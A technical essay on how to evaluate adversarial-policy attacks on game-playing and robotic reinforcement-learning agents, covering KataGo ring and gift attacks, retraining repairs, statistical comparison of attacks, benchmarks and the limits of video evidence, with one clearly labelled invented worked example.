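Removing a suspected flaw tests whether an attack depends on it, because the attack should then stop working. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the pass-adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the version of KataGo with the passing rule. The rule barely affected KataGo's ordinary strength, since the version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it. This is strong evidence that the pass-adversary had been winning through early passes. The cyclic-adversary still beat the version with the rule, so the rule did not make KataGo robust.

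Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. A runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the normal blocker. A runner trained against both opponents lost to the normal blocker 57 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent before the extra training.

They then trained new adversaries against the two retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original adversary had, but they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the original had made the runner fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining protects against attacks that confuse the victim. Masking the retrained runners would be a good way to check, because a masked runner should still fall if the new adversaries win by tripping it.

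KataGo's developers began a similar repair in December 2022. They started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions with a ring attack already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. A commenter in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved* argued that ring positions had previously been too rare in self-play for the network to learn a general way of judging them.

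The repair worked well against the original cyclic-adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search and in all 50 games with 32 visits per move. After further training against the repaired networks, the adversary recovered to the 47 per cent win rate mentioned earlier, and it won 7 of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

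Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. One new adversary beat the December network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play. It used a new method called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid moves that repeat an earlier board position, so KataGo can't make the recapture, and one of the adversary's apparently dead groups survives.

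Ring attacks also still worked. A further adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024, but yet another ring attack beat the May network in 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. Its training had used 9 per cent as much compute as the network's. (On the same accounting, the original cyclic-adversary used 10 per cent as much as its victim. This is lower than Wang and colleagues' 14 per cent because Tseng and colleagues have a higher estimate of KataGo's own training.)

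### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Since each repair had stopped the attack it was designed for, Tseng and colleagues tried a series of repairs. They started from the original KataGo victim and the cyclic-adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim partly against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. They also played every adversary against every victim.

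When victims used at least 16 visits per move, each one usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. Most adversaries could beat the victim they had just trained against, at least when it searched little, and they also did well against earlier victims. Someone who looked only at how later victims did against earlier adversaries would have concluded that the defence improved every round.

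The final victim was weaker in ordinary play than the version of KataGo from which it had started, losing 66 per cent of their games with 4,096 visits each. With the victim still at 4,096 visits, the final adversary won less often than the original KataGo, at 59 per cent, so its win rate alone would give no reason to suspect a weakness. But the adversary won by capturing rings and used only 600 visits per move.

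Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They started it from a copy of the cyclic-adversary saved before it had learned to attack rings. The new adversary learned a ring attack anyway and beat the final victim in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer suggests why the repairs generalise so poorly. Rings can differ in size and in many other ways, so the number of possible situations is enormous. An adversary that finds one that works gains little by looking for others. The variant it finds is therefore somewhat arbitrary, and a victim that learns to handle it may still misjudge many others.

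Another possible repair is to change the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and this might have made large rings hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary trained against it. The adversary had used more than four times as much compute in total as its victim, so the compute comparison can't rule out that it was simply the better player. Better evidence that it exploited a weakness is that it won with ring attacks and that a human expert could copy them.

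### Why the old attack is the wrong test

The table compares the attacker's win rates before and after it could train against the repaired victim. In the Go rows, visits measure how much the victim searches per move.

| Repaired victim | Attack from before the repair | New attack on the repaired victim |
|---|---|---|
| Runner trained against the adversary | About 10% | At least as high as the original 87% |
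| KataGo with the passing rule | 0% | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 6% without search, 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo after a year or more of training on ring positions | 0% | 91% at 512 visits (gift attack), 75% at 4,096 (ring attack) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Low single digits | 81% at 512 visits, 59% at 4,096 |

The old attack approximates a best response to the victim as it was before the repair. If the repair included training against that attack, a low win rate shows mainly that the victim learned to counter it. Over nine rounds of attack and defense, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much compute to train the adversaries as to train the victims. A real attacker with a copy of the repaired victim can also train a new adversary against it, so the evaluator has to do this first.

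The new attack needs enough compute to have a realistic chance of success, and it is worth starting some runs from an adversary that has not learned the old trick. The gift attack came from such a run. If all the new attacks fail, that is much better evidence of robustness than the failure of the old attack, though not proof.

Since these experiments, the KataGo project has added a large new network, in April 2026, and by August it had released networks based on transformers, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. The update notes on KataGo's training site report no tests against adversarial policies. Tseng and colleagues' result gives some reason to doubt that transformers alone would remove the weakness to ring attacks, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer could. Playing the original cyclic-adversary against the 2026 networks would be an easy first check.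 But if it won no games, that would be weak reassurance, because it had also won none against KataGo at 32 visits in May 2023, before further training of the adversary made the attack work again.

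## Comparing two attacks fairly: victims, seeds and sample sizes

Tseng and colleagues' gift attack won 91 per cent of its games against KataGo, and their later ring attack won 75 per cent. But the ring attack faced a newer network that searched eight times as much, so these win rates don't show which attack is stronger. To rank two attacks, an evaluator has to run both under the same conditions and then show that any difference in their win rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

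### What has to be equal

| If the attacks differ in | The comparison can go wrong because |
|---|---|
| Victim checkpoint | one attack had an easier victim |
| Access | one attacker knew more about the victim |
| Attack budget | one attack touched more agents or time steps, such as all 27 marines instead of one |
| Training steps or compute | one attacker had longer to learn |
| Tuning effort | one attack ran with settings that didn't suit the game |
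| Scoring rule | the same game counts as a success for one attack and a failure for the other |
| Number of attempts | one attack had more chances of a lucky run |

A victim needs to be identified by its training checkpoint as well as its program name. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary able to beat KataGo's Latest network also did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against an even earlier one. The attacker's access to the victim needs to be specified too. At 8 visits, the pass-adversary won 88 per cent of its games when it simulated the victim's search and 15 per cent when it did not.

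Unequal tuning is harder to spot, because researchers usually know their own method much better than its rivals. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a supposedly new algorithm that easily beats the established algorithm DQN at landing a simulated spacecraft. DQN was running with settings chosen for another task and did much better after retuning. Comparisons with the 2019 attack on robots carry the same risk, because Gleave and colleagues chose several of its settings with a random search of 100 samples on two games. A group that re-runs the attack in a different simulator may need its own search.

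*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* searches for the best number of follow-up agents, number of attacks and length of each attack, then uses those settings in its comparisons. These settings also determine how much of the team the attacker controls, so tuning them changes the attack's budget. A fairer procedure would fix the budget, try the same number of settings for each attack, and test the chosen settings with new seeds.

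Time limits are part of the scoring rule. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* shows that cutting episodes short on a simple driving task made an algorithm's average result look better and its runs look more alike. If perfectly equal conditions are impractical, researchers can put their own attack at a disadvantage, such as less compute or less access than its rival, and a win is still informative.

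### Games, attackers and victims

Suppose an evaluator tests an attack on $V$ victims, trains $S$ attackers against each, and plays $n$ games with every attacker. The average win rate $p$ then has a standard error of roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_V^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{VS} + \frac{p(1-p)}{VSn}}$$

where $\sigma_V$ is the standard deviation between victims and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation between attackers trained with different seeds against the same victim. Playing more games shrinks only the last term.

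In Sumo Humans, the three victims lost 88, 62 and 45 per cent of their games to the adversaries, an average of 65. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so luck adds a standard error of only 0.8 points to the average. But the three figures have a standard deviation of 22 points, so the standard error is 12.5 points when their average is used to estimate the average for all victims trained in this way. With only three victims, a 95 per cent interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, or 54 points. We can therefore conclude very little about the average victim from this experiment, although it measured the loss rate of each of these three precisely.

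You Shall Not Pass has only one released runner. A thousand games are enough to estimate its loss rate to within about 2 percentage points, but not to predict how a runner trained with another seed would do, because the variation between victims, $\sigma_V$, can't be estimated from one victim.

The average of 65 per cent also obscures that the attack did better than the pretrained opponents against victim 1 only. A reader who sees only the average can't tell whether every victim is moderately vulnerable or a few are severely vulnerable. Evaluators should publish a row for each victim, with the average underneath.

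Czempin and Gleave used three attackers against each of five victims, so their design can separate variation between victims from variation between seeds. If all three attackers beat one victim and all three fail against another, the difference is probably due to the victims.

But the 15 results are not independent, because attackers that share a victim face the same strengths and weaknesses. If victims and seeds contributed equally to the spread, an interval that treated the results as independent would be about 30 per cent too narrow.

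### An interval for a win rate

For one attacker against one victim, the only uncertainty comes from the games, and the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, measures it without a normal approximation. Suppose the attacker wins $w$ of $n$ games. The lower limit $p_L$ is the true win rate at which it would win $w$ or more games only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which it would win $w$ or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time:

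$$\sum_{k=w}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{w}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

Over many repeated experiments, intervals built this way contain the true win rate at least 95 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues use them in their KataGo experiments. Three of their results, each from 50 games, give the following intervals.

| Victim | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
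|---|---|---|---|
| Latest, 1 million visits | 41 | 82% | 68.6% to 91.4% |
| Latest, 10 million visits | 36 | 72% | 57.5% to 83.8% |
| May 2023 network, 32 visits | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |

The last row shows why an exact method is useful. The usual approximation estimates the error from the observed win rate, so a win rate of zero would give an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that 50 games had proved the victim immune.

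The first two intervals overlap, but the underlying rates may still differ. An interval for the difference between the rates is more informative, and it runs from about −6 to 26 points.

All these calculations assume that the games are independent. If two deterministic players always start from the same position, they will play the same game every time, so 50 games will give the evaluator a sample size of one.

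### Telling 86 per cent from 84

Two groups reported win rates of 86 and 84 per cent in You Shall Not Pass for different attacks. Even if every condition had been the same, it would take a surprisingly large experiment to tell such rates apart. The number of games needed per attack is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.8})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.1204+0.1344)}{0.02^2} \approx 5{,}000$$

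The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to a power of 80 per cent, the chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. With 1,000 games per attack, as in several of the robot papers, the power would be only about 24 per cent, and the gap would have to be about 4.5 points for the power to reach 80 per cent.

Testing several attacks requires more games, since each extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. An evaluator making five comparisons can limit the risk of a false alarm to 1 per cent for each, instead of 5 per cent, which raises the number of games needed from 5,000 to about 7,400.

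### How many seeds

Five thousand games can tell two trained networks apart, but not the two methods that produced them. A claim about methods needs several training runs of each. If results vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, detecting a true gap of $\Delta$ takes about

$$S = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs per method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training a model, applies this calculation to a measured standard deviation of 5 points. It gives 16 seeds per method for a gap of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

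Attacks can vary much more than that. In one of the StarCraft battles, EGA's results had a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds. If a rival attack varied as much, detecting a 10-point gap between them would take about 36 seeds for each attack. That is feasible for the robots. Gleave and colleagues needed about 8 hours on four processor cores per adversary, so 36 runs would take 12 days on one such machine. But 36 runs of the cyclic adversary would take 80,000 GPU-days, about five times the compute used to train KataGo's network.

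Researchers disagree about what to do with only a few runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends the interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed runs. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested bootstrap intervals using about 334,000 runs of each of eight algorithms on each of 14 tasks. They drew small samples from these runs and checked how often the intervals contained the true value. They concluded that the intervals need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task to be trustworthy, though some ways of weighting the tasks needed fewer.

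Their finding concerns average scores over a set of tasks, so 100 is not a universal minimum for attacks on one victim. But the finding is a good reason to distrust a narrow interval from five seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A statistical test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) also warns that such tests can have misleading error rates when their assumptions fail.

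The interquartile mean can hide a successful attack because it discards the best quarter of the runs, which may be the only ones that found an exploit. If one run in 20 finds an exploit, five runs have a 23 per cent chance of including at least one success, and an evaluator would need 45 runs for a 90 per cent chance.

In a paired comparison, the evaluator tests both attacks on the same victims from the same starting positions, then analyses the differences in score. This can reduce the number of runs needed, because a victim that is hard to beat lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels out. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate seeds for the agent and the environment so that the starting positions match. With a single seed, two different networks can draw different numbers of random values before the game begins and so start from different positions.

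### The best of several attackers

Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five adversaries. This is right for bounding a victim's worst case, but it overstates a method's typical strength, and does so more as more attackers are trained. Suppose a method's win rates are normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 60 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Attackers trained | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
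|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected win rate of the best | 60% | 68% | 72% | 75% | 79% |

If two groups use the same method, but one reports the best of five and the other the best of 20, the second will appear 7 points stronger on average. A group that tries more settings will also appear stronger.

Scoring the chosen attacker on fresh games removes the bias from luck in the selection games. That bias is small when each attacker plays 1,000 games. For example, if five equally good attackers have a true win rate of 86 per cent, the best score among them would be about 1.3 points too high. Fresh games can't correct for the number of attackers trained, so a report must also state that number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, similarly advises keeping training curves separate from final test results.

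Czempin and Gleave average over 15 attackers, which estimates how a typical training run does against a typical victim. Gleave and colleagues report the best of five, which shows how well an attacker can do by training several times and keeping the best result. A defence could lower the average while leaving one attacker in 15 able to win, and someone who can train 15 attackers would care only about that one. Listing the individual results by victim would let readers see both the average and the best result.

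### A common benchmark, so far for single agents

Shared software can remove many of these inequalities. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) provides a library in which researchers can combine any of its attacks, defences and trained agents. Its benchmark tests six agents, one for each combination of three learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) and two tasks (landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway).

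The attacks alter the agent's observations. FGSM makes one change in the direction that most increases the agent's error, PGD takes ten smaller steps, and JSMA changes only the most influential numbers. Including runs without an attack and eight defence settings, there are 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 combinations, although the paper's results table covers only seven of the defence settings. Each combination ran for 40 episodes on each of three seeds at five attack sizes from 0 to 0.05, a total of 115,200 episodes. The score is

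$$\frac{\int_0^{0.05} J(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}{0.05\,J_0}$$

where $J(\epsilon)$ is the agent's return under an attack of size $\epsilon$ and $J_0$ is its normal return. A score of 1 means no loss. Averaging over sizes prevents researchers from choosing the one that flatters their attack, but it can give the same score to steady moderate damage and to a sudden collapse at the largest size.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Averaging recent observations | Detector |
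|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | −2.018 |
| Spacecraft, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.634 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.170 |

The detector, which replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones, did far more damage than the attacks. Averaging recent observations helped the spacecraft but nearly halved the SAC driver's score, which the attack had not reduced. Researchers who tested each defence on only one task could easily have missed these large effects.

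The scores are less suitable for ranking agents. Each algorithm has only one trained victim per task, because the three seeds vary only the test episodes. The limit on attack size also differs between algorithms. For DQN and PPO it applies to the change in each number in the observation, while for SAC it applies to the Euclidean distance the whole observation moves. Attacks on DQN and PPO can therefore move the observation up to 2.8 times as far as attacks on SAC in the spacecraft task, which has 8 inputs, and up to 5 times as far in the highway task, which has 25. Even with this tighter limit on attacks, SAC had the lowest undefended score in the spacecraft task.

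Two of the PPO results need careful interpretation. The spacecraft agent often scored above 1 under attack, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to its weak performance when not attacked. The highway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence. It may be robust, or it may have chosen the same actions whatever it observed, which would produce the same scores.

The attacks also compute their changes from the agent's network without accounting for the defence. A defence that survives such attacks may still fail against a new attack, as with the repaired versions of KataGo.

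RoAd-RL can't compare adversarial policies because it doesn't yet include multi-agent environments, which Mohan and colleagues list as future work. For teams, Lee and colleagues implemented several published attacks in one codebase and used QMIX victims throughout. The shared code removes differences in software, but the attacks still have different budgets. For example, their random-action attack forces one agent's action with a probability of 30 per cent at each step, while their random-observation attack disturbs one agent at every step. *FightLadder* is a closer starting point for comparing trained opponents because it offers shared two-player games and an exploitability test.

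### A worked comparison with invented results

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two attacks, A and B, target four victims in a small card game without ties. The players swap seats, so the game value is a win rate of 50 per cent. A computer can calculate the best response to each victim. Both attacks have the same access and 20 million training steps, and the evaluator has tried 20 settings for each on a separate victim. Training an attacker takes 2 GPU-hours with A and 6 with B, which searches ahead.

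For each attack, the evaluator trains five attackers against each victim. The evaluator uses one set of games to select the best of the five, then plays a fresh set of 2,000 games per attacker to measure the win rates below.

| Victim | Normal opponent | A, average | A, best of five | B, average | B, best of five | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 80% | 84% | 62% | 88% | 90% |
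| 2 | 52% | 71% | 74% | 58% | 77% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 63% | 65% | 52% | 66% | 70% |
| 4 | 46% | 52% | 54% | 55% | 58% | 60% |

The next table averages over the victims. The intervals come from the four paired differences, so they reflect variation between victims as well as between seeds and games.

| Measure | A | B | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in victim's win rate, average attacker | 18 points | 8 points | A by 10 (−5 to 24) |
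| Fall in victim's win rate, best of five | 20 points | 23 points | B by 3 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Share of exploitability recovered, best of five | 70% | 86% | B by 16 (−9 to 42) |
| Training compute per victim | 10 GPU-hours | 30 GPU-hours | – |

B gives the higher lower bound on every victim's exploitability, so its results are the ones to use for the worst case. The 3-point gap is clearer than the 10-point gap because it is similar for all four victims, while A's average advantage ranges from 18 points against victim 1 to −3 against victim 4. The share recovered is uncertain mainly because victim 4's exploitability is only 10 points. A 2-point error in a win rate therefore changes that victim's share by 20 percentage points.

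The choice of attack also depends on how many attackers one can train. Against victim 1, A's five attackers won 76, 79, 80, 81 and 84 per cent of their games, and B's won 50, 52, 55, 65 and 88. Averaging the highest score in every possible group of a given number of attackers shows how well the best attacker would have done, on average, if one had trained only that many.

| Attackers trained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
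|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| B | 62.0% | 70.9% | 77.8% | 83.4% | 88.0% |

B catches up at four attackers, which take 24 GPU-hours to train, compared with 8 for A. B's lead at five comes from a single successful run, so the evaluator should train more B attackers before relying on it. The evaluator also needs more victims to establish whether A's typical attacker is stronger. Two more with a similar gap and spread would be just enough for the interval to exclude zero, while another million games against the same four victims would barely narrow it.

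## What videos of attacks can and cannot show

Researchers often publish videos or game records of an attack alongside its win rate. These recordings help explain how the attack wins, which the win rate doesn't show. They are much weaker evidence of how often the attack wins, or of which of two attacks is stronger.

### What footage has added

Gleave and colleagues recommend their videos as the best way to see how their adversaries succeed. In You Shall Not Pass, attackers won at least as often after the runner was retrained as before, so someone who saw only the win rates might have concluded that retraining had changed nothing. The videos showed that the new adversaries also lay on the ground but tripped the runner, whereas the original adversary had made it fall without touching it. The videos did not show why the original runner fell, and the masking test was needed to establish the cause.

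A game record can show that an attack's success depends on how the game is scored. *Approximate exploitability* includes a Go game in which ABR beats AlphaZero. The exploiter avoids passing until the board is almost full, and then both players pass with dead stones still on the board. Human players would remove these stones and AlphaZero would win, but most computer Go environments leave them on the board when scoring, so the exploiter wins.

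The researchers also used the records to work out what had gone wrong. AlphaZero's network gives passing a very low probability, so the search doesn't examine a pass until the end of the game. The network then rates the pass as a certain win. In one instance, enough search lowered this estimate to 0.23, where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win, but the search had already visited the pass so many times that AlphaZero chose it anyway. The researchers' best guess is that AlphaZero had seen such boards only at the start of its training and had forgotten that they lead to a loss.

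These wins are legal under the experiment's scoring rules, so they count towards AlphaZero's exploitability in that version of Go. But they are poor evidence of how AlphaZero would do against a person under the usual scoring.

People can also learn an attack from its records. Wang and colleagues report that after Pelrine learned the ring attack this way, other players used it against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The researchers also gave game records to KataGo's developer for use in training. A Go record is unusually good evidence because it contains every move, so anyone can replay the game, check that the moves were legal and run KataGo on any position. A video of a robot, by contrast, leaves out the forces in its joints and the inputs to its network.

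### Why clips are a poor way to rank attacks

Researchers usually choose which clips to publish, and they have good reason to pick those where the attack is easy to see. Hand-picked clips show only that the behaviour can occur. An attack that wins 5 per cent of its games will win about 50 out of 1,000, which is enough for a convincing video.

Even randomly chosen clips are usually too few to estimate an attacker's win rate precisely. If an attacker wins all five of five randomly chosen games, the 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval for its true win rate still extends down to about 48 per cent, since $0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.478$.

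| Randomly chosen games, all won by the attacker | Lower limit on its win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 100 | 96% |

Comparing two attacks is even harder. If one attack wins 86 per cent of its games and another wins 60 per cent, and we watch five random clips of each, the stronger attack would have more wins in its clips only about 73 per cent of the time. The two would tie about 18 per cent of the time, and the weaker attack would have more wins about 9 per cent of the time.

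Clips also don't show how attacks compare in strength. The adversaries in Sumo Humans all knelt in the centre of the ring, but they won 88 per cent of games against one victim and 45 per cent against another. In You Shall Not Pass, neither the lifeless opponent nor the trained adversary stood up, but the lifeless opponent won less than 1 per cent of games and the trained adversary won 86 per cent. A clip doesn't show how long the attacker trained or how deeply the victim searched.

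Finally, viewers can't see how hard an opponent is for a particular victim. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, writes that the adversaries "do not seem like challenging opponents to human eyes". Judging by appearance, viewers would presumably have ranked the normal blocker above the adversarial one. That ranking is correct when the opponent is the masked runner, but the adversarial blocker was harder for the ordinary runner to beat.

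This last point is based on a few striking cases, not on a controlled test of viewers' judgements, and experts may judge attacks better than casual viewers do. But even an expert who understood an attack would still need to know how often it worked.

A single clip can refute a claim that a victim never loses, if the clip is authentic and the attacker's moves were legal. In a safety-critical system, one failure may be enough to justify an investigation. But an evaluator needs results from many games to decide which of two attacks is the greater threat.

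### Striking behaviour and playing strength

An informal project written up on an online forum trained runners and blockers in You Shall Not Pass in turn, for increasingly long stretches, keeping one side fixed while the other trained. The blockers developed new behaviours, such as doing the splits, lying on their backs, sitting and jumping, and knocking the runner down with a hand.

Much of this variety came from a version of the experiment with five adversaries and a bonus for acting unpredictably. Its blockers did not beat the runners from a simpler version with one adversary, and its runners were easy to defeat. The project's author judged this five-adversary version a failure and left it out of the later analysis. Someone watching only the videos could easily have mistaken the most varied set of attackers for the strongest.

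The project also played its policies against one another and found only weak cycles. In the strongest cycles, the closest matchup corresponded to a win rate of about 54 per cent. It takes about 600 games for a 95 per cent confidence interval around that rate to exclude 50 per cent.

In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to play tag. In their system, MJTag, one network learns both to chase and to evade by playing against frozen copies of itself from earlier in training, rather than by attacking a fixed victim. Hogg and colleagues describe the robots as lunging, diving, dodging and tackling.

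The rules may explain some of these motions. A pursuer wins as soon as it comes within 0.5 metres of the evader horizontally, whether or not they touch. A robot that falls receives a penalty, but a tag ends the game at once, so a pursuer that dives and gets close enough before the game counts it as fallen avoids the penalty. Such a dive looks agile, but it might be useless in a game that continued after the tag. Hogg and colleagues acknowledge that the tagging rule limits the role of deliberate contact such as tackling.

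Hogg and colleagues also warn that some of the robots' unusual motions may exploit the simulator's contact model, which calculates what happens when bodies touch each other or the ground. Such motions could win in simulation but fail on a real robot. Other odd motions may just be poor play. The researchers say they "have not yet separated the two", and viewers can't tell them apart by eye because both look strange.

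One test would be to replay the same matches with slightly different friction and contact settings, or in another simulator. If the odd motions stopped winning while ordinary running still worked, they probably depended on details of the original simulator. Ordinary running is a necessary control because a fragile policy can also fail after such a change.

To measure progress, Hogg and colleagues played each saved copy of the network in 4,096 games against earlier copies. The Elo rating rose to about 1,200 points above the untrained network in the first 5,000 rounds of training, then stayed near that level until training ended after more than 40,000 rounds. A 1,200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 99.9 per cent. The robots' behaviour kept changing after the rating levelled off. For example, the pursuer from around round 19,000 did better against earlier evaders. New behaviour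 in a video is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become stronger overall. The ratings are also limited because they come from a single training seed and compare the network only with its own earlier copies.

### Demonstrations on real robots

Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, trained policies for four-legged robots in simulation and then ran them on real robots without further training. They present the real matches as representative cases and do not report how many were won or lost. In one match, two attackers pass the ball and score against a defender that always walks towards it. In another, an attacker misses and then scores with a second shot, which the researchers say illustrates the policy's robustness.

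These cases show that the policies can work on real robots that rely on their own sensors, but one successful second shot doesn't show how often the attacker recovers from a miss. Su and colleagues also map the reward that the attackers' network predicts from different positions, and the maps favour passing where the robots passed. But a network's predictions can't replace a record of results. KataGo, for example, predicted that it would win until just before it lost its ring.

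The simulations do provide such a record, with 1,000 games per setting. The full system, which chooses between ready-made skills such as dribbling and kicking, won 98.3 per cent of games against a stationary opponent, while a single network that controlled the joints directly won 37.5 per cent. Su and colleagues then tested their final pair of attackers against the ball-chasing defender from different starting positions.

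| Starting positions | Attackers' win rate |
|---|---|
| As in training | 89.2% |
| Defender starts in a larger area | 81.9% |
| Attackers start in a larger area | 68.9% |

Su and colleagues conclude that the policy is robust. The 20-point fall in the last row suggests a more cautious conclusion, since the attackers failed to win almost a third of those games. Clips of successful passes and goals would not have shown this.

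*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcomes of all 42 of its hardware flights, in which one small quadrotor chased another. A person steered one of the two quadrotors in six of the flights, and the paper describes only these six as qualitative checks.

The paper's main method trains against a collection of earlier opponents, with extra practice against the difficult ones. The paper compares this with training equally against every opponent in the collection and with training against only the latest opponent. The table shows some of the hardware results, with Clopper-Pearson intervals calculated from the reported counts.

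| Pursuer's training | Evader | Captures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | Hovers in place | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| Main method | Scripted, flees the pursuer and the walls | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| Main method | Main method | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| Main method | Latest opponent only | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Equal practice | Main method | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Latest opponent only | Main method | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |

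We can't rank the training methods from the flights. The last two pursuers chased the same evader, but their intervals overlap almost completely. The simulations give a clearer ranking, with 1,024 games per match-up for each of three training runs. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues score each method by the lower of its two win rates, as pursuer and as evader, against policies from the other methods. The main method scored 0.59, equal practice 0.40 and latest-opponent training 0.27.

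Even a complete count of real captures isn't directly comparable with the simulated results. A real pursuer has 12 seconds to get within 0.15 metres of the evader, while a simulated one has 10 seconds to get within 0.1 metres. The researchers used a larger distance for the real aircraft because their propeller guards can touch before their centres come within 0.1 metres of each other.

The length of a clip can change its apparent result. The plot of one published flight path stops after 10 seconds, before the pursuer caught the evader. The caption explains this, but a viewer who didn't read it would have scored the clip as an escape.

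Researchers can reasonably reply that large samples are impractical to collect on real robots. Hogg and colleagues list collisions at speed and wear from repeated falls among the obstacles to moving MJTag to hardware. Simulation alone can't replace hardware trials, because success in simulation doesn't prove that a policy will work with real friction and sensors.

This reply justifies small samples, but not leaving out the results of trials that took place, since recording who won takes almost no extra work. Some robots are also easier to test repeatedly than others. The 42 quadrotor contests lasted less than nine minutes in total, although preparing the flights and charging the batteries must have taken much longer. Twenty flights for one important match-up seem feasible, but twenty high-speed collisions between humanoids might destroy the robots.

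A few real trials can also be a useful check on a simulation. The soccer attackers won 89.2 per cent of their simulated matches. If that rate held for real matches under the same conditions, they would fail to win any of three matches only about 0.1 per cent of the time, so three failures would be strong evidence that the simulated result did not carry over. Three wins would be much less informative, because a team that wins only half its matches would still win three in a row one time in eight.

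### Turning footage into data

Footage is much better evidence when researchers sample it at random and measure what happens in it. Some studies already do part of this. For example, Wang and colleagues plot both players' forecasts for part of a randomly selected game. KataGo's estimate of its chances changes suddenly several times between moves 248 and 272, rather than collapsing once late in the game, which they describe as typical.

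Choosing a game at random prevents researchers from picking the most striking one, but a single game can still be atypical. Wang and colleagues therefore also averaged KataGo's forecast error over many games, which provides better evidence. In games that the adversary won, the error was unusually high until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. They also checked that the cyclic-adversary was not winning any games with the passing trick. This is a simple example of coding a behaviour, which means recording whether it occurred in each game.

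For simulated robots, a program can often classify the behavior. The forum project counted contacts between runners and blockers. For some blockers, the win rate depended on how much contact they made, while others won without touching the runner. Counting contacts distinguishes tripping from the original attack across every game, without anyone having to judge from a video whether two bodies touched.

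Measurements can also test a viewer's interpretation. A pursuing quadrotor may look as if it anticipates the evader's next move. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues examined five flights and found that the pursuer's motion matched the evader's projected position 0.3 seconds later better than the evader's current position. When they hid the evader's velocity from the pursuer in simulation, the pursuit slowed and captures fell. This is good evidence that the pursuer uses the evader's motion, but, as they point out, it doesn't establish that the pursuer explicitly predicts where the evader will go.

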